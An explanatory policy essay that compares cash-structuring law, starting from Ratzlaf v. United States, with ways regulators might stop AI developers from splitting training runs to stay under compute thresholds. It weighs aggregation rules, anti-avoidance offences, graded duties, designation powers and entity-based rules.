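Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report such payments, he bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank. A jury convicted him of structuring, and the judge sentenced him to prison.

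In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied to people who "willfully" broke the law, and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them.

The majority thought people might split deposits for reasons that weren't especially wicked. A shopkeeper might want to lower the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars or reveal their wealth to a former spouse. The Court also recalled a two-cent tax on cheques for $20 or more, introduced in 1862, which a person could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

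The Department of Justice had to drop many pending cases because its investigators had generally not gathered evidence of what the defendants knew about the law. People already found guilty began to challenge their convictions. Congress responded within the year by removing the word "willfully" from the structuring offence, effective 23 September 1994. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade a report.

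### What each rule would need for AI

A mechanical rule for cloud providers might treat all of a customer's training jobs as one if the provider knows they are for the same person and together they exceed a set total within a set period. A business day is long enough for cash, but training takes months, so the period would have to be much longer. The rule would also need to define who counts as the same person, which banking law leaves partly to judgement. Under *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, how several businesses with one owner are treated depends on all the facts and circumstances.

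Money is also easier to count than compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one from an industry group and one from the European Commission. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that any rule for counting compute must answer. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute? If a regulated model discovers a more efficient design, does the regulated model's compute count toward a small model built to that design? A mechanical rule works only if regulators answer these questions in advance, and developers can then plan around the answers.

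An anti-avoidance rule could ban dividing a training run to evade a threshold. This would cover methods the legislature hadn't foreseen, without restricting the many developers who train in stages for technical reasons. Prosecutors would need evidence of purpose, such as internal messages or a plan for a single run that the company later booked under three names.

The offence would still need a definition of the undivided work. Ratzlaf had one debt to pay, so it was obvious what he had divided. By contrast, a series of fine-tuning stages may never have been a single project. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid an audit has not divided any work, and punishing it would be perverse because the smaller model is probably less dangerous.

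Legislators would have to choose between the Court's standard and the one Congress adopted. The Court noted that good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice might defeat a charge of wilfully breaking the related reporting rules. If the same defence applied to AI, a large developer could get a legal opinion before splitting a run and rely on it if charged. Under Congress's 1994 standard, the opinion wouldn't help if the developer's purpose was to evade the threshold. That standard seems better suited to companies with large legal departments, but it's harsh on a small company or a researcher who misunderstands a complicated rule. For them, a civil fine would be more proportionate than prison.

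Aggregation rules and anti-avoidance rules work best together, as they do in banking. An aggregation rule can cover successive stages and companies under common control, where the relationship is easy to define. An anti-avoidance rule can cover agreements between unrelated companies. Neither would apply to independent firms that modify the same open model one after another.

### Margins, time windows and graded duties

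A regulator can also make splitting less attractive by changing the limit itself, most simply by setting it well below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. If that amount is about 10^26 FLOP and the limit is also 10^26, a developer needs only two parts to stay below it. If the limit is 10^25, the developer needs at least eleven, and each one adds cost and another chance of discovery. The margin also makes up for techniques that reach the same ability with less compute.

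Banking law includes a temporary version of this. The Treasury can lower the reporting line in a particular area for up to 180 days. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* reports that since 3 September 2026, businesses such as currency exchangers in some communities near the Mexican border have had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order also encourages them to report customers who seem to be structuring below $1,000, since people can try to stay under the lower line too.

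A limit with a time window counts only the computation used within that window. Under a limit of 10^26 operations per calendar year, a company could use 9 × 10^25 in December and the same again in January without exceeding the limit. A rolling window, which always covers the previous 12 months, would add the two together. But a company that used 8 × 10^25 every year would never cross either limit, even though it would use 2.4 × 10^26 in three years. A rule that counts everything ever used to train a model has no such gap. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a developer that has once qualified under the Californian law keeps its duties for that model.

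A time window can also cover planned work. In 2024 the American government proposed quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the reports would have covered plans for the next six months. A developer planning to train a model in stages would have had to disclose them all before finishing, unless it spread them over more than six months.

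Splitting a run saves a developer less when duties rise in steps than when they all begin at one threshold. Suppose the only threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and crossing it costs $1 million. A developer that splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into three equal parts saves the full $1 million if the law counts each part separately. Now suppose duties cost $100,000 above 10^24 FLOP, $300,000 above 10^25 and $1 million above 10^26. The three parts cost $900,000 in total, so splitting saves only $100,000. Splitting the run into thirteen equal parts would bring each just below 10^25 FLOP, but the total would be $1.3 million, more than the undivided run costs.

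Splitting generally saves nothing if the cost of complying rises in proportion to compute, because the parts together cost as much to bring into compliance as the whole. Regulators can't make every duty proportional, since half a safety framework is of little use. A company could also reuse one framework for all its parts, which would restore some of the saving. The EU grades duties to a limited extent, with basic ones for general-purpose models and heavier ones above 10^25 FLOP.

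### Reaching below the line

The European Commission can designate a capable model even if it falls below the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with the numerical tests in American bills. The power makes splitting less profitable, because the developer may bear the costs of splitting and then have to comply anyway. If splitting would save $1 million and the chance of designation is 40 per cent, the expected saving is $600,000.

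According to the Center for Data Innovation, the Commission can also move the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. Moving the threshold helps against gradual gains in efficiency. Designation is more useful against a single evader, but the Commission must first know that the model exists and then show that it is capable enough.

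Each of these choices has a cost for people who aren't evading anything.

| Design | Small developers | Researchers | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin below the dangerous level | More of them have duties, mostly for harmless models | Large academic and open projects may have to report | The government receives more reports about innocent work |
| Long rolling window | They must keep records for the whole period | Unrelated experiments can add up to a large total | Cloud providers keep customers' records for longer |
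| Graded duties | They have light duties where a single high line would impose none | Little effect if the lowest step is above academic budgets | The lowest step requires information from many more people |
| Designation | They can't be sure that a small model is exempt | An unusually capable research model may acquire duties after release | The regulator needs information about models below the line |

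ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objects that open projects don't fit traditional models of ownership, so it may be unclear who should report. This affects few people when the threshold is high. The government expected its 2024 proposal to cover no more than 15 companies, all well resourced, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*.

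The $10,000 threshold for banks' cash reports hasn't changed in over 50 years, while inflation has steadily reduced its real value. In a letter, two members of Congress say that banks filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, and cite a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 per cent of such reports (Orrick, 2026). If that share still holds, law enforcement will never access about 20 million of the 2025 reports. *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary told Congress in September 2026 that the administration was moving towards relaxing the requirements. A fixed compute threshold would become outdated in the same way, but much faster, because computing gets cheaper every year.

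### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most counting problems by regulating the companies that develop frontier AI. In their sample text, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They take no position on how strict the duties should be. These duties could range from publishing information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

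They argue that training compute no longer predicts well what a model can do. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as a large one. Some risks don't come from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems.

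An entity rule would also remove the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The company would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose decisions likely to substantially increase abilities or risks, whether or not it called the result a new model.

This would defeat several forms of splitting, because a company's spending is the same whether it trains a model in one run or ten, and at one site or fifty. Ball had earlier argued, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a compute threshold encourages companies to use less compute, which they already want to do. Companies generally want to grow, so a rule based on size works against their interests less often. The clustering of Japanese firms below a tax threshold suggests that some will still stay small, or appear to,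 if it saves them money.

The most obvious way to evade an entity rule is to divide spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal existence, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be easy to notice. Their argument is convincing for a well-known company that suddenly acquires several research subsidiaries, but less so for a contractor with no ownership ties to the developer, or for a developer that regulators have never heard of.

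The sample text also has a timing gap. A company could spend $900 million in the last three months of one year and $900 million in the first three months of the next, and stay below $1 billion in both calendar years. A rolling window would fix this. Regulators would also have to decide which spending counts as advanced AI research, so the proposal avoids some of the difficulties of counting compute but introduces accounting problems.

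Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves discuss a more serious objection, that the rule would miss dangerous models made by smaller companies. If a frontier training run costs $100 million, a company could complete several a year without spending $1 billion. They accept that an entity rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

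A later proposal, described in Lawfare, would require all frontier developers to join a self-regulatory organisation with legally binding rules. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that its regulation would be stifling. The organisation would need to define a frontier developer, and a company could still try to stay just outside that definition.

### Thresholds as a cheap first filter

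Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the thresholds are crude, but argue that regulators need some cheap way to decide which models to examine. Transformer points out that if a law relied only on direct tests of dangerous abilities, developers would have to test every new model. That would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and many startups couldn't afford them. Other measures, such as the number of users, are often available only after release, which may be too late.

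Spending on research doesn't have this drawback, since a company knows its budget in advance, but it is a weaker guide to any particular model. One company could spend $1 billion on many modest models, while another spends $200 million on a single powerful one. Heim and Koessler would combine the compute filter with tests of ability, to help catch the most capable models, and user numbers, to help catch the most widely used. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

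Using a threshold as a filter also reduces the reward for splitting. If crossing the threshold requires only a notification and some tests, and heavier duties follow only from bad results, a developer with a harmless model has little to gain by staying below it. A developer that expects its model to fail the tests has the most to gain, and is also the one a regulator most needs to find, so a filter still needs an aggregation rule.

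The two approaches can also be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, that training one model above a compute threshold could bring the whole company under the law. SB 53 partly does this, but a company's revenue matters only once it has passed the compute threshold, so a large company that successfully splits its training escapes both tests. If passing either test were enough, a large company could not escape the law by splitting its training, and a small company with a very large model would still be covered. However, more companies would then have duties, including some large ones whose models pose little risk.
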